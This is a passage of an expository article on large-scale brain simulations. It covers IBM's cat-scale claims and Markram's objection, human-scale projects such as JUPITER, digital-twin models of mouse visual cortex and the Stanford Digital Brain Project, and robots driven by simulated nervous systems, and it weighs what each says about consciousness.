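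Neither the Allen Institute's model of visual cortex nor the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku includes neuromodulators. Billeh and colleagues tuned the Allen model's synapses to match recordings from awake mice, so its fixed connection strengths reflect the waking state, and they did not provide a second set for sleep.

None of these networks falls asleep by itself. *Sleep Modelling across Physiological Levels* notes that large-scale cellular models leave out the interaction between the body clock and the pressure to sleep that builds up during waking. That interaction helps determine when an animal's arousal nuclei change their activity, whereas in a simulation the experimenter chooses when to change the parameters.

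### Is the brainstem only a switch?

Leaving out the brainstem is reasonable if its only role is to keep the cortex in a suitable state, but some researchers think it does much more. The neuroscientist Björn Merker argued in 2007 that the upper brainstem brings together an animal's needs, the objects around it and its possible actions, and that this is enough for a basic form of experience. His evidence included animals that stay active after losing their cortex and children born with most of the cortex missing. Many of these children are awake for part of the day, smile, cry and respond differently to familiar people.

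The neuropsychologist Mark Solms places the source of consciousness in the same region but emphasises feeling. In his account, the most basic experiences are feelings such as hunger, pain and breathlessness, through which an animal senses how far its body is from the state it needs. The cortex adds detailed perceptions and thoughts, but these are conscious only because of the brainstem. He points out that very small injuries to the brainstem can cause coma, while people can lose large areas of cortex and remain conscious.

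The usual reply is that the brainstem enables consciousness without producing it, as a power supply does for the picture on a television. Coma after brainstem injury cannot show whether the brainstem produces consciousness or only enables it, because both views predict it. Phillips, Bachmann and Storm (2018), in *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells*, similarly distinguish levels of arousal, which nuclei below the cortex control, from the information that cortical pyramidal cells transmit. Damage to particular cortical areas can remove particular experiences, such as the perception of colour or movement, which suggests that at least these contents depend on the cortex.

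That reply works better for perception than for feeling. Loss of colour vision shows that the cortex contributes colour, but it does not show whether a child without most of the cortex feels pain. Defenders of the enabling view can say that smiling and crying might occur without experience, or that some of these children have working cortex left. Merker's supporters can answer that the same doubt about behaviour would apply to much of the evidence for feelings in animals. The children cannot report what they feel, and there is no agreed measure to use instead.

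If the brainstem only enables consciousness, a constant current or a lower potassium leak could in principle replace it in a simulation, as long as it had all the relevant effects on the cortex, including apical–somatic coupling. If Merker or Solms is right, these simulations leave out the part of the brain where experience begins, and simulating more of the cortex in greater detail would not make up for the omission.

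## What did the claims of cat-scale and human-scale simulation amount to?

Since 2005, several teams have announced simulations as large as a cat's cortex or a whole human brain. The teams did run most of them, and fitting so many model neurons into a computer is difficult. But nearly all the networks used point neurons, often connected at random, and the teams seldom compared the simulated activity with recordings from real brains. The simulations are therefore good evidence of how large a network computers can hold, but only weak evidence about how brains work.

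### IBM's mouse, rat and cat

The best-known series came from IBM's Almaden laboratory in California, where the computer scientist Dharmendra Modha led a group that wanted to build brain-like computers. Modha (2007) reported a network of 8 million neurons with 6,300 synapses each, connected in an artificial pattern. The simulation took 10 seconds to run one second of activity, during which the average neuron fired once. The group called this run mouse-scale, although Modha later put it at 40 per cent of mouse scale. Within months, the group ran a rat-scale simulation with about 56 million neurons and 448 billion synapses at the same speed.

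The group's program, C2, saved time by updating neurons at every time step but synapses only when a spike arrived (Modha 2007, *Supercomputing 2007*). If a neuron fires once a second and each step is a millisecond, C2 has to update that neuron's synapses in only one step out of a thousand.

Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009), in *The Cat is Out of the Bag*, described two larger simulations on Dawn, a supercomputer with 147,456 processors. The runs filled almost all of Dawn's 144 terabytes of memory. Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, reports that the cat-scale network had 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses. He also says that all of the group's models had at least 5,485 synapses per neuron, which would make the total at least about 8.9 trillion.

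The cells were point neurons that fired less readily if their input continued. The synapses were more elaborate, with four types of channel and lasting changes in strength. The model included a thalamus, and much of the model's wiring followed statistics from cat cortex. But the group had not yet divided the cortex into areas such as visual and motor cortex, or added the long-range connections between them.

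To test the network, the researchers gave it a stimulus in the shape of the IBM logo and watched the activity spread. Modha writes that the spread closely resembled what experimenters see in real brains, but he gives no numerical measure of the resemblance. He also writes that the network alternated between active and quiet periods, and that it was not learning the logo.

The US defence research agency DARPA paid for the work through SyNAPSE, a programme to develop brain-inspired chips. Giulio Tononi was a member of IBM's SyNAPSE team. The cat-scale network matched the capacity of 1,000 planned chips, so its size was a sensible target for engineers regardless of how closely it resembled a cat's brain.

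### From "cat-scale" to "cat"

IBM called the run "near real-time" in its press release, but Modha's announcement gives a speed 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time in one place and 83 times slower in another. At those speeds, simulating one second of activity takes between 83 seconds and nearly 17 minutes.

Press coverage soon stopped distinguishing between a cat's brain and a network with as many neurons. The veterinary magazine article *Computer research claws forward* (dvm360, 2010) said that researchers had taught a computer to think like a cat. Two years after the run, the headline of Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (2011) still credited IBM with "All of the Cat Brain". But according to The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009), Modha had said before the announcement that the simulation was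 not as powerful as a cat's brain in function.

On 23 November 2009, Henry Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, Bernard Meyerson, and copied in reporters. *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* (Burt, 2009) reports that Markram called the announcement a hoax and a deception of the public, and said that the simulation was "not even close to an ant's brain in complexity". IBM had been his partner in Blue Brain since 2005, but Modha's group was now a competitor.

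He objected on scientific grounds that the neurons were points, without branches or detailed ion channels. This was correct, but he exaggerated in calling their equation the simplest imaginable, since it included adaptation. He also denied that the software was new. In the full letter, which jbenet (2012) reposted online, he says his own team had run tens of millions of such points as a benchmark four years earlier, and that most simulators for parallel computers could do what C2 did.

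That second charge is harder to defend. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), Ben Chandler of Boston University doubted that other neural simulators could handle 147,000 processors, and praised IBM for spreading the work so evenly that the load varied by only 0.3 per cent. Chandler's team was competing with IBM for the same DARPA programme, so he had little reason to flatter IBM. The run also won the Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards high-performance computing and does not require a simulation to be biologically realistic.

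Modha argued in his defence that he had always said "cat-scale", and IEEE Spectrum reports that he corrected every journalist who called the simulation a cat brain. IBM continued to support the work, and Modha (2010) announced in *IBM's Pat Goldberg Memorial Best Paper Award* that the paper had won one of the company's own awards. Still, a general reader could easily take "cat-scale simulation" to mean a simulation of a cat's brain, and IBM benefited from the confusion.

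Markram's own project, Blue Brain, was open to similar criticism. Mind Hacks' *Media cat and mouse game with brain simulations* (2009) points out that earlier headlines had wrongly credited it with simulating a mouse brain. Markram also hoped that Blue Brain would one day be conscious, and compared it to Pinocchio. But Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* says the activity of both groups' networks resembled sleep rhythms or epilepsy far more than a cat's behaviour, because neither network had senses or a way to act.

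### The human-scale claims

Izhikevich had simulated more neurons than a human brain contains before any of these claims were made. Gruber (2013) reproduces an account from Edelman's institute of a simulation with 100 billion neurons and a million billion synapses, about 10,000 per neuron. It used a simpler version of the thalamocortical model that Izhikevich and Edelman later published. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on 27 processors.

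Even at one byte per synapse, this network would need a petabyte of memory, about seven times as much as Dawn had in 2009. The program presumably recalculated each connection as needed instead of storing it. That would also explain why this version had no plasticity, because changes to a synapse cannot last if the program doesn't store them.

In 2012 Modha's group reported simulating 530 billion neurons, about six times as many as a human brain has. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time on Sequoia, a newer supercomputer at the same laboratory as Dawn. Its neurons imitated those of TrueNorth, the chip developed under SyNAPSE, which allows each neuron only 256 inputs. The network therefore had about 137 trillion synapses, far fewer than Izhikevich's. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) note in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip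 Memory Accelerators* that TrueNorth also restricts the neurons' behaviour, the delays between them and the precision of their synapses. IBM itself said the run was not a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain.

In 2013 a Japanese and German team used NEST to simulate 1.73 billion randomly connected neurons, with 10.4 trillion synapses, on Japan's K computer. One second of activity took 40 minutes. The slowdown factor is the computing time divided by the brain time simulated, so here it is

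$$\frac{40\times 60\ \text{seconds}}{1\ \text{second}}=2{,}400$$

The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku needed up to 32 seconds to simulate one second, so it ran up to 32 times slower than real time. Izhikevich's run took 50 days to simulate one second, which is $50\times 24\times 60\times 60$, or 4.32 million, times slower than real time.

A slowdown factor depends on the program and the machine as well as the model. NEST's developers calculated that a better algorithm would cut the time needed to simulate one second of activity in a network of 520 million neurons from 28.5 minutes to 5.2 minutes on the same supercomputer. The slowdown factor for the same network would fall from 1,710 to 312. The factor also depends on firing rates and the length of the time step. IBM used steps of 1 millisecond in its mouse-scale and rat-scale runs and 0.1 milliseconds in its cat-scale run.

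Fudan University in Shanghai built a "digital twin brain", later renamed the Digital Brain, with up to 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses spread over 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). The team based the connections between regions on brain scans and adjusted the model until its simulated fMRI signal closely followed a real person's. This is a stricter comparison with human data than was attempted for the other human-scale simulations, but the match partly results from the fitting, and many different patterns of spikes can produce the same fMRI signal. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, point out that the platform does not store individual synapses.

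### What happened on JUPITER

The latest human-scale claim comes from a paper by Golosio and colleagues and concerns JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany. They estimate that JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the numbers in the human cortex, and store every synapse individually. Tangermann writes in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the team had demonstrated that such a network could run on JUPITER, but Golosio and colleagues report no such run.

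The largest network that Golosio and colleagues actually ran had 230.4 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses. They ran it on 1,024 GPUs of another machine, Leonardo, in Italy. The network projected for JUPITER would have 87 times as many neurons and 39 times as many synapses.

Their achievement was a faster way to build a network. Each GPU stores the synapses onto its own neurons, along with a stand-in for every neuron on other GPUs that sends them spikes. The sending GPU needs a matching list to route its spikes. Both GPUs generate the same list by running identical random-number generators from the same seed, so they don't have to exchange lists. For a model of 32 macaque visual areas, this method cut construction time from 686 seconds to 55.5.

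Because the GPUs do not communicate while they build the network, four of them can build their share of a much larger one as if thousands of other GPUs were present. The researchers used this method to estimate the memory needed for networks too large for them to run. The test shows whether a network would fit in memory, but no neurons fire during it, so it cannot show what the network's activity would look like.

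In 2009, Modha predicted that human-scale simulation in nearly real time might be possible by 2019. In 2025, the human-scale network on JUPITER was still a projection.

In 2026, Schöfmann and colleagues reported simulating a square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 point neurons and 300 million synapses, 22.7 times faster than real time. At that speed, an hour of activity would take less than three minutes to simulate, compared with 100 days at the K computer's slowdown factor. This makes it practical to study learning, which can take hours or days.

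Both papers describe checks that compare one program's results with another's. Golosio and colleagues compared the macaque model's spikes with those from an earlier version of their software, and Schöfmann and colleagues compared their results with those from NEST. Such checks show that a program solves its equations correctly, but not that the equations describe a brain. The last column of the table covers that question.

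| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Compartments per neuron | Source of the wiring | Slowdown factor | Validation against brain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, about 2005 | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | 10,000 | Several | Cat visual cortex | 4,320,000 | None described |
| IBM mouse-scale, 2006 | 8 million | 50 billion | 6,300 | 1 | Artificial pattern | 10 | None described |
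| IBM rat-scale, 2007 | 56 million | 448 billion | 8,000 | 1 | Statistics from mammals | 10 | None described |
| IBM cat-scale, 2009 | 1.62 billion | 8.6 to 8.9 trillion | About 5,500 | 1 | Statistics from cats | 83 to 1,000 | Visual resemblance |
| IBM on Sequoia, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | About 260 | 1 | Macaque tracts | 1,542 | None |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 6,000 | 1 | Random | 2,400 | None |
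| Fudan Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | About 560 | 1 | Human brain scans | — | fMRI, used in fitting |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 | Hundreds | Mouse connection atlas | Up to 32 | No score announced |
| Leonardo, 2025 | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | 11,250 | 1 | Random | — | None |
| JUPITER projection, 2025 | 20 billion | 100 trillion | 5,000 | 1 | Random in the benchmark | Not run | None |
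| Square millimetre of cortex, 2026 | 77,000 | 300 million | 3,900 | 1 | Rat and cat cortex | 0.044 | Checked against NEST only |

### Why the number of neurons says little

The ranking of the simulations depends on whether one counts neurons, synapses or compartments per neuron. IBM's 2012 network has five times as many neurons as Izhikevich's but only a seventh as many synapses. The Fugaku model is much smaller than either, but each of its neurons has hundreds of compartments.

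A total count also leaves out how the neurons are connected. Swapping two neurons of the same type doesn't change the statistics of a random network, but swapping a neuron in a brain's visual cortex with one in its motor cortex would connect each to the wrong inputs and targets. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex made the same distinction when he commented on the JUPITER plans. Tangermann quotes him as saying that researchers may be able to make simulations "of the size of a brain", but not "simulations of the brain".

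The worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, illustrates the difference. *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a Scientific American excerpt from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, explains that researchers had long had a complete map of the worm's connections, but at the time nobody had come close to simulating its whole nervous system. The map did not show which synapses were excitatory, and there were no good models of the individual cells. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models built on this map now reproduce some of the worm's behaviour, which required better data rather than more neurons.

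Seung also argued that Markram's accusation applied to Blue Brain. Anyone can solve a huge number of equations and call the result brain-like, he said, so a project needs a criterion for success, and he thought Blue Brain had none. Using more detailed neurons does not solve this problem. The 2015 Blue Brain paper later compared the simulated circuit with recordings from living animals, which partly answers his objection.

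The number of neurons is a poor guide to consciousness even within one brain. The human cerebellum contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, but the dynamic core hypothesis excludes it from the neural basis of consciousness. Dendritic integration theory requires apical dendrites, which a simulation built from point neurons lacks regardless of its size.

### Do full-size networks behave differently?

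Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich work, thinks size itself matters. He told New Scientist that large networks "can do qualitatively different things than small ones", as quoted by Tangermann. There is good evidence that shrinking a network changes its activity, and some of the reasons are mathematical.

Suppose that a neuron has $K$ inputs of strength $J$, which fire independently at a rate $r$. Its average input $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ around that average are proportional to

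$$\mu = KJr,\qquad \sigma^2 = KJ^2r$$

If a modeller keeps a twentieth of the inputs and makes each one 20 times as strong, the average stays the same but the variance becomes 20 times as large. Making each input only $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, times as strong restores the variance but reduces the average to 22 per cent of its original value. A constant current can make up the difference, so that a smaller network can have realistic firing rates.

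Correlations between neurons are harder to preserve. In a random network of $N$ neurons that each receive $K$ inputs, two cells share a fraction $K/N$ of their inputs on average. With 10,000 inputs per cell and 100,000 neurons, that fraction is 10 per cent. If the network shrinks to 20,000 neurons and each cell keeps its 10,000 inputs, the fraction rises to 50 per cent, and the cells tend to fire together more than they should. Inhibition cancels part of this effect. In 2015 Sacha van Albada, Moritz Helias and Diesmann showed mathematically that a modeller can preserve correlations in a reduced network only within limits, even if the firing rates are right.

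Joglekar and colleagues' thinned-out model of visual cortex fits this result, since its average firing rates recovered but some other features of its activity did not.

This evidence supports simulating cortex at its natural density, which is already possible in a model of one square millimetre, but it does not show that a network must be as large as a brain. In the random network on Leonardo, each neuron has 11,250 inputs, and two neurons share about 0.55 inputs on average ($11{,}250^2/230{,}400{,}000$). In a network of 20 billion neurons with the same number of inputs each, two neurons would share less than 0.01 inputs on average. Shared input is negligible in both cases, so this effect gives no reason to expect new behaviour from the larger network.

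A better argument for size is that small models lack some of the inputs that real cortex receives, such as those from the long-range fibres missing from the Blue Brain microcircuit. A simulation of the whole cortex could supply much of this input from its own neurons, but the input would be realistic only if the long-range connections were accurate. Golosio and colleagues acknowledge that their random benchmark lacks the structure of real cortex, where many connections reach only a few hundred micrometres and a limited fraction of neurons project to distant areas.

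## How do artificial-network digital twins differ from mechanistic simulations?

All the simulations described so far are mechanistic. Their builders put together model cells and connections, then run the equations to see what activity results. To build a digital twin of the cortex, researchers instead start by recording how neurons respond to many stimuli. They then train an artificial neural network, a program made of simple units joined by adjustable weights, to predict those responses. One such twin can predict how thousands of individual neurons in a particular mouse will respond to a new film, although it contains no dendrites, spikes or thalamus.

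### How researchers make a twin

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes a digital twin of mouse visual cortex built by a team led by Andreas Tolias. The team recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 awake mice, which watched films with their heads held still but could walk on a treadmill. According to Stanford University's *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (2025), the films included *Mad Max* because mice see movement better than detail. The excitatory neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters a firing cell, and the team measured the glow with a microscope.

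The microscope measured each cell only six or seven times a second. A burst of three spikes at 200 per second lasts about 10 milliseconds, so it can fit between two measurements. The recordings therefore can't show directly whether a cell fired a burst or spread the same spikes over a tenth of a second.

The network has four parts:

- The perspective module uses the position of the eye to work out how the film looked to the mouse.
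- The modulation module turns running and pupil size into an estimate of the animal's behavioural state.
- The core combines the outputs of both and calculates features of the film. It uses filters that cover space and time, as well as units that store information from earlier frames.
- The readout converts these features into a prediction for each recorded neuron.

For neuron $n$, the readout calculates roughly

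$$\hat r_n(t)=f\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{512} w_{nk}\,h_k(x_n,y_n,t)\Big)$$

Here $h_k$ is the strength of the core's $k$-th feature at time $t$ and position $(x_n,y_n)$, the place in the visual field to which the neuron responds. The weight $w_{nk}$ sets how much that feature affects the neuron's predicted response, and $f$ keeps the prediction positive.

Training reduces the difference between the predictions $\hat r$ and the recorded responses $r$. Wang and colleagues measured this difference with the Poisson loss,

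$$L=\sum_{n,t}\big(\hat r_n(t)-r_n(t)\ln \hat r_n(t)\big)$$

If the recorded response is 2, a prediction of 2 gives a loss of 0.61, while predictions of 1 and 4 give 1.00 and 1.23. An error of a given size costs more when the response is weak than when it is strong, which suits neurons because their strong responses also vary more. The program then changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

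$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

This is gradient descent, and $\eta$ sets the size of each step.

An experimenter can record one mouse for only an hour or so at a time, which provides little data for learning from scratch how visual cortex works. Wang and colleagues therefore pooled more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice and trained a single core on all of them. For each new mouse, they kept this core fixed and fitted only the other three parts, using 4 to 76 minutes of film.

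### Accuracy and anatomy

A real neuron responds slightly differently each time it receives the same stimulus, so even a perfect model could not predict every response exactly. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by an estimate of the highest possible correlation. On this scale, the median neuron scored above 0.65 in every new mouse after less than 30 minutes of training film. Networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour of film.

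At a score of 0.65, the twin accounts for roughly 42 per cent (0.65 squared) of the variation that a perfect model could predict. The twins still clearly improved on earlier ones, and Tolias calls them "impressively accurate".

The twins also predicted responses to stimuli unlike their training films, including still photographs, flashing dots and patches of drifting stripes. For the drifting patches, 16 minutes of ordinary film was enough to bring the median score above 0.55. Among the 43 per cent of neurons with an orientation index above 0.3 in the twin, the preferred orientations in the twin and the mouse differed by a median of 7 degrees. The mechanistic model of mouse visual cortex has not been tested this way, because its cells do not correspond one to one to the cells of any mouse.

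Wang and colleagues then applied the method to MICrONS, a project that recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse and then imaged the same cubic millimetre of tissue with an electron microscope. They treated each neuron's 512 readout weights as a "functional barcode". A simple statistical classifier used the barcodes to identify which of four visual areas a neuron belonged to with 68 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. For 11 types of excitatory cell, its accuracy was 32 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for guessing. Deeper cells give noisier recordings, so the classifier might have been detecting depth, but the barcodes improved its predictions even when depth was already included as an input.

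Other MICrONS studies used the barcodes to predict which neurons connect and details of dendrite shape in layer 4. The twin received no anatomical data during training, but the classifier needed examples of neurons whose anatomy was known. The results show that a neuron's responses carry information about its structure, but the twin does not model that structure.

### Four differences from a mechanistic model

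The parameters fitted in a mechanistic model represent quantities measurable in tissue, such as the strengths of synapses between identified cell classes. In the twin, training sets nearly all the parameters, and most of them are weights in the core that correspond to no anatomical feature.

This difference affects what researchers can conclude from a model's internal parts. A compartment in the Hay model represents a piece of dendrite, so its voltage can be right or wrong. The units in the twin's core don't represent particular cells, and only the readout corresponds to a known neuron. Researchers can still ask whether a network's units collectively resemble neurons. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) describes a method that predicts each neuron's activity from a weighted sum of the network's units, and then each unit's activity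 from a weighted sum of the neurons. If the brain and the network represent images in the same way, both predictions should work.

Artificial networks that predict neurons' responses well often have many internal features that those neurons do not share. WAM's *Study finds AI processes visual information differently from human brain* (2026) reports that a team at York University in Canada tested vision networks with 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images, plus 300 images in other visual styles. The networks generally predicted the recorded neurons' responses well, but those responses predicted many of the networks' internal features much less well. The York team tested other networks, so the mismatch in Wang's twin could be larger or smaller.

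Two networks can also give the same answers using different computations. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte describes images designed to make models disagree, such as a digit that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7. Comparing people's answers on these images with the models' can rule out models that performed equally well on ordinary digits.

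A digital twin is very useful for testing the effects of changing the stimulus. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes using digital twins to screen more than a million images per neuron and to design new images to excite or suppress a chosen cell, which would be impossible in an animal. Researchers can then show the most promising images to a real mouse. But they cannot use Wang's twin to block a calcium channel or silence the higher-order thalamus, because it has neither. Wang and colleagues did remove the modulation module, which lowered accuracy by 2.8 per cent. This measures how much pupil size and running add to the prediction, but not how a mouse's cortex would behave without its arousal system. A mechanistic model can simulate each of these biological interventions if it includes the relevant part, although the result is only as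 reliable as the model's parameters.

The two kinds of model also tend to fail differently outside the data they were built on. A mechanistic network with wrong parameters may fall silent or produce seizure-like activity, which is easy to notice, whereas a twin may produce plausible activity that is wrong. Wang's twin was trained on data from awake mice watching a screen, so there is no reason to trust its predictions for an anaesthetised mouse. Some errors appear even under the conditions it was trained on. Ding and colleagues found that the places on the monitor to which its neurons respond tended to lie closer to the centre than standard measurements suggest, perhaps because of the network's design. When they applied the standard method to the twin's responses, the difference largely disappeared.

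Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a language model trained on someone's diary to illustrate the general problem. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Recordings of neurons contain far more information, but they are still consistent with many possible mechanisms.

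### Training networks with biological parts

Training a network of model neurons by gradient descent is a compromise between the two approaches. Chen, Scherr and Maass (2022) did this with the point-neuron version of the Allen Institute's V1 model in *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex*. The trained network could solve several visual tasks, including some that required combining information from different moments, and it tolerated noise well. It also encoded images in some of the ways that real neurons do, which the researchers think explains its tolerance of noise.

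Spikes make this kind of training difficult. Gradient descent requires an estimate of how a small change in a weight would change the error, but a small change usually has no effect on whether a point neuron fires, and at the threshold it abruptly switches the neuron between firing and not firing. Researchers usually replace this jump with a smooth curve when they calculate the gradient.

In networks like this, training normally changes the strengths of existing synapses, while the modeller fixes which cells connect and whether each cell excites or inhibits its targets. If an excitatory synapse has a strength of 0.1 and the training rule calls for a reduction of 0.3, the program sets the strength to zero, because a negative value would make the synapse inhibitory. Training can switch off a connection but not add one. The trained network combines the measured wiring diagram with strengths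 chosen for the task. Those strengths are at best predictions of the real ones, because a different set might solve the task equally well.

Other software, such as *BrainFuse* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), trains networks of more detailed neurons that follow the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the sodium and potassium channels behind a spike. These equations are smooth, so the researchers could derive exact gradients. To save time, they used longer time steps and solved the equations less precisely, and training took only about 1.6 times as long as with simple point neurons. The detailed neurons generally matched or outperformed the simple ones at classifying images and sounds, especially when the input was noisy.

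Adding ion channels to an artificial network does not by itself give its units dendrites. In one BrainFuse demonstration, researchers trained a small network to imitate a detailed model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron with 639 synapses. A single layer of weights summed the inputs before they reached the simulated cell body. Even if this network copied every spike, it would have no separate voltage in the apical tuft, so the event that triggers BAC firing could not occur in it.

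The simulator Jaxley trains compartmental models by gradient descent, which can adjust channel densities along a neuron's branches. The gradient gives the direction in which to change every parameter at once, while an evolutionary search like the one Hay and colleagues used has to try a great many candidates. Gradient descent therefore makes it more practical to train networks with active dendrites, but different mixtures of channels can still fit the same recordings.

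### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

On 2 November 2026, Stanford University announced a plan to extend the twin approach to the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team wants to record about 14,000 hours of brain activity from roughly 100 people over five years. Private donors are funding the project, but Stanford has not disclosed the amount. Nine days after the announcement, Chan (2026) reported in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

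The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a plan to train a model to match people's behaviour and recordings of their brain activity from two kinds of scanner. A 7-tesla MRI scanner can locate activity to within about a millimetre but tracks changes slowly. A wearable helmet detects the magnetic fields of active neurons with millisecond timing but locates them less precisely. The researchers propose that combining the recordings with behaviour could give a finer picture of brain activity than either scanner provides, one that rivals recordings from inside the brain. They plan to test the model on conditions left out of its training, on other groups' data and against simpler models, and to share the data and software.

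The Transmitter also notes that questions remain about the project's usefulness and feasibility. The claim about resolution is the most doubtful. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains so many neurons that very different patterns of firing among them would look the same to a scanner. Participants will use the two scanners one after the other, so no moment of activity will be measured by both. The model may fill in the missing detail plausibly, but only recordings from inside the brain could show whether that detail is correct.

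Daniel Yamins, one of the scientists involved, told Chan that the team wants to predict where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased to a healthy state. But passive recordings often don't fully determine a model's parameters, so a model trained on recordings from people watching and describing scenes might predict their responses to new scenes very well and still be wrong about the effect of an implant or a drug.

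In the University of Warwick's *how close are we to a digital twin human brain*, Ruohan Zhang reserves the term "digital twin" for a model that represents one individual and stays connected to that person's brain through new data. The twin of the MICrONS mouse could not stay connected in this way, because the researchers had to kill the mouse to image its tissue.

Other organisations, including Meta and Neuralink, have released or begun building similar models, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). The article also describes a published debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether models that predict brain activity can also explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

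### Twins and theories of consciousness

Dendritic integration theory implies that Wang's twin is not conscious, because it has no apical dendrites to couple to a cell body and no thalamus to control the coupling. This would hold even if the twin predicted every response of a conscious mouse's visual cortex. Activity circulates inside the twin's core, but the neurons the twin represents don't influence one another, because the readout calculates each neuron's response from the core's features without using its predictions for other neurons.

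Functional theories of consciousness could support a different conclusion, because they do not require dendrites. Computational functionalism, for example, holds that the right computation is enough for consciousness. But the York results suggest that a twin can match a brain's responses without performing the same computation. Someone who considers only inputs and outputs would more readily accept a good twin than someone who also requires the same intermediate steps. Even judged only by inputs and outputs, Wang's twin is a poor candidate, because it covers only part of the visual system and does not use its predictions to report or do anything.

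The Stanford model would be harder to judge. Participants in its first experiments will describe what they experienced, and the team wants the model to match people's behaviour as well as their brain activity. If the team succeeds, the model may describe scenes much as a person would, including what it was like to watch them. But it would have learned this from people who had those experiences, so its descriptions would be weak evidence that it had experiences of its own.

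## What changes when a simulated brain is given a body?

Almost none of the networks described so far can affect their own next input. The Allen Institute's model of visual cortex receives the same film whatever its neurons do, and the Izhikevich–Edelman network has no sensory input. When an animal turns its head, the image on its retina changes, and eating reduces its hunger. Several teams have added this kind of feedback by connecting simulated nervous systems to robots or virtual bodies.

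A body gives researchers a new way to test a simulated brain, but they learn little about the brain from watching the body walk if the body has its own program for walking. It is less clear what a body adds to the case for consciousness. People who are dreaming or paralysed can have experiences without acting on the world, but they have all had living bodies since before birth.

### The closed loop

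An embodied simulation repeats four steps:

1. Simulated sensors turn the state of the body and its surroundings into input for sensory neurons.
2. The network runs for a short time with that input.
3. An interface turns the activity of selected neurons into commands for muscles or motors.
4. The body moves, which changes what the sensors pick up next.

If $x$ is the state of the network and $b$ is the state of the body and its surroundings, one round of the loop is

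$$x_{t+1}=F\big(x_t,\,S(b_t)\big),\qquad b_{t+1}=G\big(b_t,\,M(x_{t+1})\big)$$

$F$ stands for the equations of the neurons, $S$ for the sensors, $M$ for the motor interface and $G$ for the physics of the body. When a network is shown a film, $b$ follows a fixed sequence and $M$ is missing. In a closed loop, if the network turns the body too far to the left, its next input is the view from that position. The network's behaviour also depends on $S$ and $M$, which modellers often have to invent because nobody has measured them.

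The slowdown factor limits which networks can control a physical robot. Suppose each round covers 15 milliseconds. The mouse cortex on Fugaku, which runs up to 32 times slower than real time, would need up to 480 milliseconds to compute its response. A cup dropped by a robot falls 1.1 metres in that time. The detailed rat cortex cited by Bossard and colleagues would need about 13 seconds. A virtual body avoids the problem because the physics program can pause until the network catches up. *Connecting Artificial Brains to Robots in a Comprehensive Simulation Framework* (2017) gives this as the reason for simulating the body as well as the brain.

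Simpler networks can run fast enough to work with a real machine. In *Cortical Spiking Network Interfaced with Virtual Musculoskeletal Arm and Robotic Arm*, Dura-Bernal, Zhou and colleagues (2015) connected a single spiking model of cortex to both a simulated arm and a physical robotic one.

### Edelman's brain-based devices

Gerald Edelman preferred real robots, because a simulated environment contains only what its programmer thought to include. From the early 1990s, his institute built a series of robots named Darwin, which he called brain-based devices. Each had a simulated nervous system with a "value system", a group of units that responded to important events, such as a particular sound. Their response strengthened the connections that were active at the time.

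In 2004 Anil Seth, Jeffrey McKinstry, Edelman and Jeffrey Krichmar used Darwin VIII to study how a brain keeps track of which features belong to which object. The robot moved around a room with pairs of coloured shapes on the walls. If the target was a red diamond, the other shape might be a green diamond or a red square, so neither colour nor shape alone was enough to identify the target. The robot's simulated nervous system had about 53,000 units and 1.7 million connections. Each unit represented a group of neurons and had a firing rate and a phase, which stood for the timing of the group's spikes.

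During training, a tone sounded when the robot saw the target. The tone activated the value system, and the robot learned to turn towards the target even without the tone. Units in different areas that responded to the same object became active in phase. When the researchers disabled the re-entrant connections between areas, the robot was much worse at picking out the target.

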